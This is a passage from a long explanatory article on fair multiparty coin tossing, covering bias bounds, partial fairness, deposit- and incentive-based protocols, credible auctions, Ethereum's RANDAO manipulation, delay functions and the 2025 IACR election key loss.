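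This calculation fails near the end, because the last coin decides the result if the others are tied. The remedy is to reveal r coins in the first round, r − 1 in the next, and so on down to one. This makes about r²/2 coins in all, so the chance that the last one decides the result is only of order 1/r.

With three parties, the default is a two-party toss rather than a single bit, and two colluders could extract about 2r hints from it. Haitner and Tsfadia designed a version that reveals less and has a bias of order (log r)³/r. Alon and Omri, in *Almost-Optimally Fair Multiparty Coin-Tossing with Nearly Three-Quarters Malicious*, extended this to any fixed number of parties with fewer than three quarters corrupted.

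Buchbinder and colleagues improved the three-party bound to √(log r)/r and handled larger groups by adding random noise to the current probability. The noisy value serves as the default and is split into shares among the parties who would need it. Too little noise reveals the coming coin, but too much moves the default far from the true probability, and a coalition that sees the default first can then profit by quitting a second time. The best amount of noise depends on the size of the group.

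| Parties | Corrupted | Bias, leaving out constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/r |
| Any even number | Half | 1/r |
| Any fixed number | Fewer than two thirds | 1/r |
| 3 | 2 | √(log r)/r |
| Any fixed number | Fewer than three quarters | (log r)³/r |
| 4 | 3 | About 1/r^(2/3) |
| 5 | 4 | About 1/r^(4/7) |
| Many (n) | All but one | n/√r |

The last row is the majority protocol, whose bias grows with the size of the coalition because each member can spoil one coin. The rows for four and five parties are of purely theoretical interest, because the theorem of Buchbinder and colleagues requires the number of parties to be at most half of log log r, with logarithms to base 2. For four parties, this means at least 2²⁵⁶ rounds. The theorem does establish that 1/√r isn't a barrier for small groups.

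For large groups, 1/√r is probably the smallest possible bias. Beimel, Haitner and colleagues proved that if the number of parties is at least some fixed power of the number of rounds, no protocol can beat the majority protocol by more than logarithmic factors. For smaller groups of three or more, the best possible bias was still unknown in 2022, and Buchbinder and colleagues called this the main open question in the area. The uncertainty is only a factor of √(log r) for three parties, but it is much larger for four or more.

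### Allowing a measured amount of unfairness

A coin toss has a natural measure of unfairness, its bias, but most other computations don't. Gordon and Katz (2010), in *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, developed a general measure that Katz had suggested earlier. It compares a real protocol with an ideal one, in which a trusted party always delivers the output to everyone. The real protocol is 1/p-secure if, for every attack on it, there is an attack on the ideal one such that no efficient test can distinguish their effects with an advantage of more than 1/p, apart from a negligible amount. A 1/p-secure coin toss therefore has a bias of at most 1/p.

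Older approaches to partial fairness could fail badly by this measure. In one, the parties exchange noisy versions of the answer, with less noise each round. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random number from 1 to 1,000 and want to know whether the numbers are equal. With a trusted party, Alice can make Bob output "equal" only one time in a thousand. In the noisy protocol, she can quit after the first round, when Bob's answer is still almost random, and he outputs "equal" about half the time.

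Gordon and Katz instead use a secret round with the same decoys as the completely fair protocols, which replace the other person's input with a random one. Alice may already know the true answer, so her best plan may be to quit the first time it appears. If it turns up by accident with probability α in each earlier round, she picks the right round with probability at most

1/r × (1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …) = 1/(αr).

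Gordon and Katz proved that no other strategy beats this bound. The true answer appears whenever the random input matches Bob's real one. If he has m possible inputs, α is therefore at least 1/m, and pm rounds are enough for 1/p-security. No completely fair protocol can tell two laboratories whether they gave an incident the same score out of ten, but 1,000 rounds are enough for a limit of 1%.

If both sides have too many possible inputs but the answer has only a few possible values, the protocol can occasionally insert a random answer as a decoy. This takes about p² rounds for each possible value, or about 20,000 rounds for a yes-or-no answer with a 1% limit. The limit applies to each run, so the opportunities to cheat add up over repeated runs.

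Even this weaker goal can be impossible when there are too many possible inputs and too many possible answers. Gordon and Katz consider two people who want to swap long secrets, each of whom can check whether a value is the other's real secret. Decoys don't help, because each person recognises the real secret as soon as it arrives. In any protocol, one of them learns the other's secret first at least half of the time and can then quit, so 1/p-security is impossible for any p noticeably above 2. Moran and colleagues described an early version of this result as relying on exponentially hard one-way functions, but the proof published in 2010 doesn't need that assumption.

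They also found that 1/p-security can conflict with the standard guarantee of security with abort. If two people compare long strings for equality, no protocol can offer both once p is noticeably above 4. Security with abort requires that a protocol almost never output "equal" for different strings, even if someone quits. A cheat who sees "equal" therefore knows the answer is true and can quit before the other person sees it.

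In *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2018), Beimel, Omri and Orlov extended 1/p-security to larger groups with fewer than two thirds corrupted, but the number of rounds quickly becomes impractical. By their formula, four parties with yes-or-no inputs, two of them corrupted, need about 6.6 million rounds to keep the failure below 1%. Five parties with three corrupted need about 110 trillion. Their protocol for small input ranges also lets the coalition learn more about the honest parties' inputs than a trusted party would reveal. They proved that some functions have no 1/p-secure protocol without an honest majority if the number of parties grows with the security parameter.

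## 2014 to 2026: deposits and incentives in place of an honest majority

Secret rounds limit how much a cheater can achieve, but for more than a few parties they usually take too many messages to be practical. From 2014 onwards, cryptographers also worked on protocols in which a coalition can cheat but loses by doing so. Cleve's theorem doesn't rule out such protocols, but they rely on a new assumption, that corrupted parties care about their own rewards and quit only if they gain by it. A fine does not stop an adversary who will accept any loss to wreck the computation.

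### Making the quitter pay

*Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin* (Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2014) attached a deposit to a commitment. A party that opens its commitment in time gets the deposit back. Otherwise, the deposit goes to the other party. Bitcoin can enforce this rule because a payment can carry conditions, including a deadline. *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (Bentov and Kumaresan, 2014) extended the idea to any function.

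In the two-party case, Alice and Bob first run a protocol with security with abort. It splits the result into two random-looking halves, gives one to each of them, and publishes a check value for each half so that anyone can recognise the right one. They then proceed as follows, here with deposits of $600:

1. Bob locks $600. Alice can collect it by publishing both halves by Friday. Otherwise it goes back to Bob.
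2. Alice locks $600. Bob can collect it by publishing his half by Thursday. Otherwise it goes back to Alice.
3. Bob publishes his half and collects Alice's $600.
4. Alice combines the halves and learns the result. She publishes both halves and collects Bob's $600.

| What happens | Who learns the result | Alice's balance | Bob's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both publish | Both | $0 | $0 |
| Bob never publishes | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
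| Alice goes silent after step 3 | Only Alice | −$600 | +$600 |

Bob has to lock his money before Alice locks hers, because otherwise he could collect hers without ever locking his own. Alice can still withhold the result, but then Bob is guaranteed $600.

Whether a $600 deposit is enough depends on how much Alice gains by quitting. Suppose she and Bob are tossing for a prize of $1,000, and Bob tosses his own coin if she quits. If she quits when she sees that she has lost, she gets an even chance of the prize, worth $500 on average. With a $600 deposit, she loses an average of $100 each time she quits. With a $400 deposit, she gains an average of $100 each time she quits, or $50 per toss, since she loses half of the tosses.

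In general, a party profits by quitting when the gain from suppressing a result exceeds the deposit. The deposit must therefore cover the gain from suppressing the worst possible result, not just the average gain. With no deposit, cheating earns Alice an average of $250 per toss, but a $300 deposit wouldn't stop her, because she decides after seeing the result.

The gain can also come from outside the protocol. Suppose Alice and Bob represent two laboratories that want to know whether their incidents together exceed a limit, and a "yes" would cost Alice's laboratory a $5 million contract. Losing $600 is then worth it to Alice if it keeps the answer from Bob. A larger deposit would help, but Alice may not have $5 million to lock up, and Bob may not know about the contract.

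In larger groups, the parties must also agree on who quit before they can fine anyone. Protocols with identifiable abort let them do this. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release* (Cohen, Doerner and colleagues) notes that the known ones are substantially less efficient than protocols that abort without identifying a culprit.

Bitcoin plays the part of the judge in Blum's divorce example. Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, point out that a blockchain typically stays secure only if a majority of those running it are honest, even though most of the parties tossing the coin may be corrupt. So deposits move the honest-majority assumption from the parties to the people who run the payment network. That can still be an improvement, since those people usually have no stake in the toss.

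### Fairness when parties want to win

A coin toss may not need a deposit, because losing the toss can serve as the penalty. This happens in Blum's protocol when Bob knows which result Alice wants. Chung and colleagues asked whether losing can also serve as the penalty in larger groups.

In their model, each party publicly prefers 0 or 1 and receives one point if the result matches its preference. A protocol has cooperative-strategy-proof fairness, or CSP-fairness, if no coalition can noticeably raise its members' total expected points by deviating while everyone else follows the rules. The definition uses the total because colluders can share their winnings.

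Colluders have less reason to bias a coin toss when they want different results. Two colluders who both want a 1 expect one point between them from a fair toss, and 1.2 points if they raise the probability of a 1 to 60%. If one wants a 1 and the other a 0, they get exactly one point between them whatever the result, so they have nothing to gain from cheating.

Chung and colleagues found a protocol that is CSP-fair against up to n − 1 colluders when all parties but one want the same result, for example when A wants a 0 and B, C and D want a 1.

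1. Everyone commits to a random bit.
2. A opens its commitment.
3. B, C and D open theirs.
4. If B, C or D fails to open, the result is 0. Otherwise it is the XOR of all the opened bits.

A alone can't gain, because it has to decide whether to open before it sees the other bits. B, C and D can see the result before they open, but if one of them quits, the result is the one they don't want. If A joins two of them, the coalition still prefers a 1 overall, so quitting in step 3 still hurts it. If A joins only one of them, the pair gets one point either way.

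If A and B collude, B can still refuse to open whenever the result would be 1, so the result is always 0 and the chance that C and D win falls from one half to zero. CSP-fairness permits this because A's gain equals B's loss. A small outside payment would be enough to give the pair a motive. Chung and colleagues also considered a stronger guarantee, under which no coalition can make an honest party worse off. They proved it impossible against n − 1 malicious colluders when there are three or more parties who don't all agree.

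Even CSP-fairness against n − 1 colluders is impossible when each result has at least two supporters. Suppose A and B want a 0, while C and D want a 1, and A colludes with C and D. The coalition gets two points from a 1 and only one from a 0. To stop A from quitting for its own benefit, the protocol would have to make the result 1 whenever A quits. But then the coalition can have A quit whenever the toss is about to come up 0. Chung and colleagues proved that no other rule works, even if the colluders can quit but not lie.

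### How large a coalition can be

Wu, Asharov and Shi (2022), in *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss*, worked out what is possible against coalitions smaller than n − 1. The limit depends on how the parties' preferences divide. If the larger camp has at least two and a half times as many members as the smaller one, a protocol can withstand a coalition as large as the larger camp minus half of the smaller one, rounding that half down. For more even splits, the limit is roughly two thirds of the larger camp plus one third of the smaller. For 100 parties, this gives:

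| Larger camp | Smaller camp | Largest coalition that can't gain |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 80 | 20 | 70 |
| 60 | 40 | About 53 |
| 50 | 50 | About 50 |

So incentives help most when nearly everyone wants the same thing, and hardly at all when the group is evenly split. Opposed preferences inside a coalition remove its motive, but a divided group also lets a coalition recruit a few members of the other camp and sacrifice them, as A's accomplices did.

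To see where the limit comes from, suppose that in a group of ten, eight want a 1 and two want a 0, which gives a limit of seven. Each camp prepares a hidden random bit, and the result is the XOR of the two bits. The camp of eight splits its bit into shares so that any seven members can recover it. Once both bits are fixed, the camp of two opens its bit first, and then the camp of eight opens its own. If the camp of eight fails to open its bit, the result is 0.

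A coalition that prefers a 0 must have more members from the camp of two than from the camp of eight. It therefore has at most one member from the camp of eight, and one member alone can neither read that camp's bit nor block it. A coalition that prefers a 1 doesn't want to block that bit, since the result would be 0. It can gain only by reading the bit early and then interfering with the other camp's bit, which takes eight colluders, seven from the camp of eight and one from the camp of two.

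These limits depend on commitments and other cryptography that an adversary with unlimited computing power could break. *Game Theory Does Not Always Help* (Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues, 2026) proved that the incentive approach gains essentially nothing against such an adversary. If half or more of the parties may be corrupted, no game-theoretically fair coin toss exists, even with a broadcast channel and a bounded number of rounds. The only exception is a group of four in which three prefer the same outcome.

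Liu-Zhang and colleagues showed that the approach also fails without a broadcast channel once a third of the parties may be corrupted, even if the adversary's computing power is limited. The only exception is a group of six in which five share a preference. For 100 parties with a single dissenter, the limit therefore falls from 99 colluders to 49 without computational assumptions, and to 33 without a broadcast channel.

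### Mixed and private preferences

Real parties often care about several outcomes to different degrees. A company in a draw for one of three contracts might value them at $5 million, $3 million and nothing. In *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, Zhang and Wu (2025) showed that CSP-fairness is possible against some majority coalitions even with such preferences. They reduce the problem to one in which every party spreads the same total value over the outcomes. One of their two protocols requires a limit on the number of colluders, and the other requires a limit on the share of the total value that colluders control. The second limit makes sense when a few parties have most of the money at stake. They also proved an impossibility result for tosses with two outcomes that nearly matches what their protocols achieve.

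All of these protocols require the parties' preferences to be known. A party that wants a 1 but claims to want a 0 could quit and benefit from the intended punishment. Parties may also be unwilling to publish their true preferences, which can reveal business secrets. Branco, Soni and colleagues (2025) therefore use an authority that certifies each party's preference and publishes only totals. If a coalition deviates, the honest parties still receive a result, but from a coin weighted against the coalition. The thresholds are the same as with public preferences, or nearly so. This brings back a trusted party, but it only has to certify preferences, not toss the coin.

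### Fake bidders and the free option

Counting corrupted parties may be pointless in auctions. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) observe in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* that an online auctioneer can create thousands of fake bidders, so most participants may be dishonest even if every real one is honest. Secure computation could replace the auctioneer, but without an honest majority it would offer only security with abort. David, Gentile and Pourpouneh (2021) point out in *FAST* that an adversary in a private auction could then see the outcome and abort without penalty.

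An auctioneer with fake bidders has a free option. In finance, an option is a right to trade without an obligation to do so, and its owner normally pays for it. The auctioneer can look at the result, accept it if the revenue is high enough, and otherwise have a fake bidder quit.

One remedy is to have bidders commit to sealed bids and lock deposits, which they lose if they don't open their bids. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher. The auctioneer can raise the price by opening a fake bid just below the winning one. If a fake bid is higher than every real bid, opening it would prevent a real sale, so the auctioneer leaves it unopened and forfeits the deposit.

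A proof in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) shows how large the deposit must be. In the proof, scaled to dollars, a bidder's value for the item follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $1,000, so the best reserve price is also $1,000. Suppose the auctioneer adds a fake bid of $1,100, with a deposit of $800.

- With probability 33.3%, the real bid is at least $1,100. The auctioneer opens the fake bid and earns an extra $100, which adds $33.29 on average.
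- With probability 3.5%, the real bid is between $1,000 and $1,100. The auctioneer leaves the fake bid unopened and loses $800, which costs $28.01 on average.
- Otherwise the real bid is below the reserve price, and there is no sale with or without the fake bid.

The fake bid therefore earns $5.28 on average, but it would lose $1.72 on average with a deposit of $1,000. If the deposit is even slightly below the reserve price, some fake bid is profitable, though that bid may have to be only a little above $1,000.

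The exponential distribution makes very high values extremely rare. Heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few bidders may value the item at many times the typical amount, are harder to deal with. Suppose each of two bidders has a value of at least x dollars with probability 1,000/x, for any x of 1,000 or more. Economists call this an equal-revenue distribution, because every take-it-or-leave-it price of $1,000 or more earns $1,000 on average from each bidder. A bidder is half as likely to pay $20,000 as $10,000, but the sale brings in twice as much.

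An honest auction between these two bidders earns $2,000 on average, whatever the reserve price. If the auctioneer adds a very high fake bid and always opens it, the bid acts like a higher reserve price, so the average is still $2,000. But when the fake bid beats both real ones, the auctioneer can instead forfeit the deposit and sell at the second-highest real bid. This pays whenever that bid exceeds the deposit. Because that can happen with any deposit, a larger one reduces the auctioneer's average gain but never eliminates it. With a deposit of $100,000, a very high fake bid gains about $10 per auction on average.

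*Credible Auctions via MPC Gadgets* (Ferreira, 2026) avoids the problem by limiting what the auctioneer knows when it decides whether to quit. Ferreira's auction uses secure computation only to identify the winner, without revealing anything about payments. The bidders then reveal their bids in sequence, and those who refuse pay a penalty. Computing the winner and the price together in one secure computation doesn't help, because the auctioneer can see both before it quits.

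An auctioneer who quits after the first step knows whether a fake bidder won, but not how much the real bidders would have paid. The auctioneer can therefore no longer wait for the rare auction in which quitting would be extremely profitable. Ferreira proves that this limits the value of being able to quit, and that a finite penalty is enough to make cheating unprofitable. This penalty is the sum of the most the auctioneer could expect to earn from each bidder alone with a take-it-or-leave-it price. For the two bidders above, the sum is $2,000, and Ferreira shows that with equal-revenue distributions any smaller penalty leaves a profitable way to cheat.

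The full theorem covers bidders with independent values, provided that extremely high prices bring in almost no revenue on average. The equal-revenue distribution is the borderline case, since every price brings in the same average revenue. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) had already handled heavy-tailed distributions with deposits and an ascending price, but bounded the number of rounds only on average. Ferreira's auction always finishes in a constant number of rounds.

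Calculating the penalty still requires an estimate of how much each bidder might pay. From 2018, cryptographers built delay functions, which need neither an estimate nor a deposit because they keep the result hidden until the deadline for quitting has passed.

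## 2018 to 2026: public randomness and delay functions

A randomness beacon publishes a new random value at regular intervals, which anyone can use to run a lottery or pick a sample. If several parties produce the value together, they are tossing a many-sided coin, and whoever contributes last may see the result in time to change it. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, has had this weakness since September 2022, when it began using such a beacon to choose who adds the next block of transactions to its records.

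### The last reveal in Ethereum

Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds and groups 32 slots into an epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes. In each slot, one validator may propose a block and earn the income from it. Validators are participants who have locked up some of the currency as a stake, and the network picks proposers at random in proportion to their stakes. The randomness comes from a running value called RANDAO, which works as follows:

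1. The proposer signs the number of the current epoch with its private key and puts the signature in its block.
2. The network turns the signature into a random-looking number and XORs it into the running value.
3. If the proposer publishes no block, the running value stays the same.
4. The value at the end of an epoch determines the 32 proposers of the epoch after next.

Proposers can't choose what they contribute, because each key has only one valid signature for a given epoch. But they can refuse to reveal it, like Alice with her sealed bit. The proposer in the last slot can use the cheat from Cleve's proof by computing the final value with and without its own block, then deciding whether to publish.

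Suppose a lottery uses the value at the end of an epoch, and the last proposer holds a fifth of the tickets. If it always publishes, it wins with probability 0.2. If it is willing to withhold its block, it gets two draws and loses only if both go against it, so it wins with probability

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

A validator company that controls the last two slots can choose among four combinations and wins 59% of the time. With three slots it can choose among eight and wins 83% of the time. For a fair coin, being able to withhold one block raises the probability of winning from 1/2 to 3/4, as in Blum's telephone toss.

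A proposer that withholds loses the income from its block, which acts like a small deposit. Alice had to gamble on Bob's new coin when she hung up, but the proposer already knows what the result will be if it withholds. It profits whenever withholding turns a loss into a win and the prize is worth more than the lost income.

### What a large staker can gain

Even without a lottery, a staker can withhold blocks to win more slots. With 20% of the stake, it expects 6.4 of the 32 slots in an epoch. If it holds the last slot but not the one before, it can compare two lists of future proposers. Choosing the better list gains it about 0.8 slots on average, net of the blocks it withholds. This happens in only 16% of epochs, so the average gain is about 0.13 slots per epoch. Longer runs of slots at the end give it more choice but are rarer.

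Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) calculated the most a staker can gain by withholding. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice affects both the immediate reward and the choices available later. A full model of RANDAO has too many states to write down, but a staker's power to manipulate the next draw depends only on how many consecutive slots it holds at the end of the epoch, from 0 to 32. With these 33 states, they found the best strategy on a laptop in fewer than ten rounds of improvement. For a staker with 20% of the stake, holding the last slot is worth 0.90 future slots, and holding the last two is worth 1.66. The best strategy therefore sometimes accepts fewer slots in exchange for a longer run at the end.

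In January 2025, *Forking the RANDAO*, by Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, added a second kind of attack, which removes someone else's contribution. Suppose a staker holds the second-to-last slot of one epoch and the first slot of the next, and an honest proposer holds the slot in between. The staker builds a block in its first slot but keeps it secret, so the honest proposer builds on the block before the secret one. In its second slot, the staker publishes both of its blocks as a rival branch.

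Validators follow the branch with more votes. If the staker has a share α of the stake, its branch has α votes from each of two slots, plus a bonus of 0.4 that Ethereum gives to a block published on time. The honest branch has 1 − α. The rival branch can win if

2α + 0.4 ≥ 1 − α,

which means that α must be at least 20%. The network then discards the honest block, and its signature no longer counts. Other arrangements of slots allow this attack with a smaller stake, but it adds little below 20%.

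| Share of the stake | Share of blocks, by withholding | Share of blocks, by withholding and forking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |

Of the first two columns of results, only Alpturer and Weinberg's figures for withholding are known to be the best possible in their model. Nagy and colleagues couldn't prove that their combined strategy is optimal, so the true maximum may be higher. Both models count every block as equally valuable, so a staker that can see which blocks carry high fees could do better. Reynouard has since developed a more efficient way to compute the best withholding strategies (*Pseudo-MDPs*, 2025).

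The gains are small for most stakers because good opportunities are rare and the prize is only a few slots out of 32. The same 20% staker could gain much more in the lottery, which has a single jackpot. With a fifth of the tickets, its chance of winning would rise from 20% to about 24%, averaged over all epochs, whether or not it holds the last slot. RANDAO may therefore be good enough for choosing proposers but not for a draw with a large prize.

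### Looking for withheld blocks

If a proposer withholds its block, its signature stays secret, so nobody else can compute the outcome that publishing the block would have produced. The missing block also looks just like an outage. Nagy and colleagues therefore searched two years of Ethereum's records, up to October 2024, for statistical traces.

The largest staking pool, Lido, held 28.1% of the stake. It missed at least one block in its run of final slots in 80 epochs. If it had done so on purpose, it should have received more slots than usual two epochs later. It actually received 746, while chance alone predicts about 752. Random variation is about 23 slots either way, so this test could miss a few deliberate cases but probably not 80. In 12,883 other epochs, Lido published all its final blocks even though withholding some would have won it more slots. (Many separate companies run Lido's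 validators, and they would have to cooperate to exploit this.)

Alpturer and Weinberg also found no rise in missed blocks towards the end of epochs. Forking is easier to check, because the discarded block is public and anyone can work out what would have happened if it had stayed. Nagy and colleagues found two cases, too few to show intent, in which Lido displaced another proposer's block and ended up with eight slots instead of seven.

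Ethereum could fine proposers who miss their slots, but this would also punish proposers for outages, and validators miss about 0.95% of blocks anyway. Longer epochs would reduce the gain, and a smaller bonus for blocks that arrive on time would make forking harder. According to Nagy and colleagues, none of these changes would remove the bias entirely.

### Beacons with an honest threshold

A beacon can avoid the last-reveal problem if its members don't contribute anything new in each round. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, has run such a beacon, drand, since 2019. Its members hold Shamir shares of a secret signing key. In each round, they jointly sign the round number, and the random value is a hash of the signature.

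A simplified version can reuse the Shamir's scheme example, in which any three of the shares 59, 90, 34, 93 and 65 recover the secret 42, modulo 101. Suppose the round number corresponds to the value 5, and a signature is the secret multiplied by this value. The correct signature is then 42 × 5 = 210, which is 8 modulo 101.

Nobody needs to reassemble the key to compute this. Each member multiplies its own share by 5 and publishes the result, which is a partial signature. The five partial signatures are 93, 46, 69, 61 and 22. Members 1, 2 and 3 combine theirs with the same multipliers as before:

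3 × 93 − 3 × 46 + 69 = 210, or 8 modulo 101.

Members 3, 4 and 5 need different multipliers but get the same answer:

10 × 69 − 15 × 61 + 6 × 22 = −93, or 8 modulo 101.

In this toy version, anyone could divide a partial signature by 5 and learn the share. Real systems do the multiplication on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Anyone can check the partial signatures and the final one, so participants can ignore a false contribution.

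The result is the same whichever three members take part, so no member can influence it by staying silent. Even all five together can't change it, because only one signature is valid for a given key and round number. Two members can't block the result, since the other three can produce it without them.

Three colluders can compute the value for any future round. They can't change these values, but in a lottery that lets players pick their numbers, they can pick the winning ones. This collusion is harder to notice than a withheld block in Ethereum, which leaves a gap. Raising the threshold to four would make early knowledge harder to get but, as with any shared secret, make the beacon easier to block. The members must also generate the original key together, which is itself a joint random choice and needs an honest majority.

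### Hiding the result until it is too late to quit

A protocol can do without an honest majority by making the result slow to compute. The simplest case is Blum's telephone coin toss, modified so that Alice uses a time-lock puzzle. She can create the puzzle quickly, but solving it takes, say, at least an hour, however many computers the solver has.

1. Alice picks a random bit a, locks it in a puzzle and sends the puzzle to Bob.
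2. Bob has one minute to pick a random bit b and send it to Alice.
3. Alice reveals a. If she doesn't, Bob spends an hour solving the puzzle and finds it himself.
4. Both output a XOR b.

Alice still learns the result first, but she gains nothing by hanging up, because Bob will get the same result an hour later. If her puzzle contains no valid bit, he counts it as 0 and outputs b, which she couldn't predict when she made the puzzle. Bob can't read a before choosing b, because he has only a minute to reply and the puzzle takes an hour to solve. If he misses the deadline, Alice counts b as 0 and outputs a, which he doesn't yet know.

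Once Bob has the puzzle and has picked b, his default output is a XOR b, but he needs an hour to compute it. Cleve's theorem assumes that a cheating party can compute the default output before the next message is due. The protocol breaks that assumption but satisfies the theorem's others.

The usual way to make a computation slow is repeated squaring. Start with 3, square it ten times, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 253 each time. This gives

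3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71, 234, 108, 26.

Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. With a modulus of several hundred digits and a billion squarings, the calculation can take minutes or hours. Anyone who knows that 253 = 11 × 23 can take a shortcut. Powers of 3 modulo 253 repeat after 110 steps. Ten squarings raise 3 to the power 1,024, which is 34 more than a multiple of 110, so the answer is 3³⁴ modulo 253, which takes fewer multiplications. For a billion squarings, the shortcut saves almost all the work.

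Alice uses the shortcut to create her puzzle quickly, but a public beacon must prevent anyone from knowing it. The Chia blockchain, which started in 2021, keeps anyone from knowing it by squaring in a class group, a mathematical structure that can be set up without anyone generating secret primes.

Cryptographers call a slow calculation of this kind a delay function. A verifiable delay function, which Dan Boneh and colleagues defined in 2018, also comes with a proof that others can check quickly. Benjamin Wesolowski's method works like this for the example above. The checker names a random prime, say 7. Since 1,024 = 7 × 146 + 2, the solver sends 3¹⁴⁶, which is 234 modulo 253. The checker then confirms that

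234⁷ × 3² = 26 modulo 253.

Real systems use much larger primes, but the check still takes only a few hundred multiplications, even if the solver did a billion squarings. One honest machine can therefore do the slow computation for everybody.

For a group, each member publishes a random value before a deadline, and the delay function then turns all the values into the result. In Ethereum, it could process the final RANDAO value. The last proposer could still choose between two values, but it wouldn't know which one wins the lottery until after its slot had passed, so its chance would stay at 0.2. For a beacon with five members, the three designs compare as follows:

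| Design | Who can bias the result | Who can know it early | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members reveal in turn, and missing values are skipped | The last member | The last member | Only all five together |
| Any three members can sign | Nobody, after an honest set-up | Any three | Any three |
| A delay function, if it outlasts the deadline | Only all five together | Only all five together | Nobody, if one honest member contributes and runs the computation |

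### Delay functions are necessary and sufficient

Bonneau and colleagues had proved that any fair coin toss without an honest majority implies a delay function. The converse was harder to prove, because a calculation can be slow to finish even when some digits of its result are easy to predict, and a cheater who can predict one useful digit may be able to bias the toss. Protocols can scramble the result with a hash function, but the usual proof then assumes that the hash is an ideal random function, and no real program meets that assumption.

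*Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (Ball, Christ and colleagues, 2026) proved that delay functions alone are enough for n parties to toss a fair coin, even if up to n − 1 of them are malicious. All earlier protocols needed assumptions that nobody knows how to satisfy in the plain model, which has no idealised components or trusted set-up. Together with the proof that delay functions are necessary, this result shows that fair coin tossing with a dishonest majority is possible if and only if delay functions exist.

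The equivalence doesn't require quick checking, which is difficult to achieve. Hashing a value a billion times in a row is a simple way to cause a delay, but others may have to repeat all the work to check the result. In the random oracle model, the parties' only cryptographic tool is an ideal hash function. Ananth and Lin (2026) note in *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* that ordinary time-lock puzzles are impossible in this model. The University of Vienna's *Two papers accepted at Eurocrypt 2026* announces work on the corresponding impossibility for verifiable delay functions.

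Practical designs therefore rely on extra mathematical structure, such as that of repeated squaring, which a large quantum computer could exploit to find the shortcut. Ananth and Lin constructed a time-lock puzzle that resists quantum attackers in their model, but the puzzle is a quantum state, so an ordinary network could not carry it.

### The price of a speed limit

A delay function replaces the assumption that most parties are honest with an assumption about the fastest computer any of them might have. An attacker gains an advantage from a faster processor but not from more processors. If the attacker's machine is ten times as fast as the public ones, the delay on the public machines must be more than ten times the time the attacker has to decide.

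In Ethereum, that time is longer than one slot. A staker that holds the last ten slots of an epoch knows all its own signatures in advance, so it can start computing as soon as the last honest proposer has published, about two minutes before the epoch ends. It can compute all 1,024 possible results in parallel. A staker with 20% of the stake gets ten final slots in a row only about once in 120 years. Protecting against such a staker with a machine ten times as fast would take a public delay of more than 20 minutes, which is longer than three epochs. The network would therefore have to choose proposers further ahead than it does now.

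If an attacker beats the delay, the protection disappears completely. The last proposer again gets two draws instead of one, and its chance in the lottery goes back to 0.36. Adding honest members wouldn't help, and nobody could tell from the published values that someone had a faster machine.

Whether anyone would build such a machine depends on its cost. A staker with 20% of the stake can gain about 0.22 blocks per epoch by withholding. If each block earns its proposer $150, that gain is worth around $2.7 million a year. A machine that beats the delay would pay for itself within a year if it cost less than this to build and run, even without counting lotteries or other uses of the beacon. In 2026, *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* analysed attackers who buy faster hardware when it is profitable, and found that many proposed delays are too short to deter them.

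## 2022 to 2025: thresholds that failed in operation

Every proof about a threshold assumes that at most t parties are corrupted. In a real system, somebody has to judge how many parties could be corrupted and how often honest people will lose keys or sign things they can't read. In three incidents between 2022 and 2025, the cryptography worked correctly but these judgements were wrong.

### The IACR election: three keys out of three

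The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its officers online using Helios, a voting system that encrypts the votes and divides the power to decrypt them among trustees. In autumn 2025 it held a month-long election for seven positions, with three trustees, and needed all three of their keys to decrypt the votes.

On 21 November the IACR announced that one trustee had irretrievably lost their key, so nobody would ever learn the result. According to the announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*, requiring all three keys ensured that no two trustees could collude to work out the result or read individual votes. The IACR annulled the election and immediately started a new one. heise online's *WTF* reports that the IACR also lowered the requirement to two of the three keys and introduced a fixed procedure for managing them, and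 that the trustee resigned.

A reader commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) noted that the new rule lets two trustees read the votes together, which the old rule was meant to prevent. This is the usual trade-off of secret sharing, and its size depends on how often trustees fail. Suppose each trustee has a 1% chance of losing their key and a 1% chance of being willing to collude to read the votes, independently of the others.

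| Keys needed | Colluders who learn nothing | Lost keys it survives | Chance of losing the result | Chance that enough trustees would collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 252,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 102,000 | 1 in 102,000 |

On these figures, the change made a lost election about 100 times less likely and a successful plot about 300 times more likely. The change was probably worth making, since the old rule could be expected to fail once in 34 elections. But a successful plot is more serious than a lost election, because the IACR can repeat an election but can't make votes secret again once someone has read them. A fourth trustee would have kept the old protection against two colluders and still allowed for one lost key.

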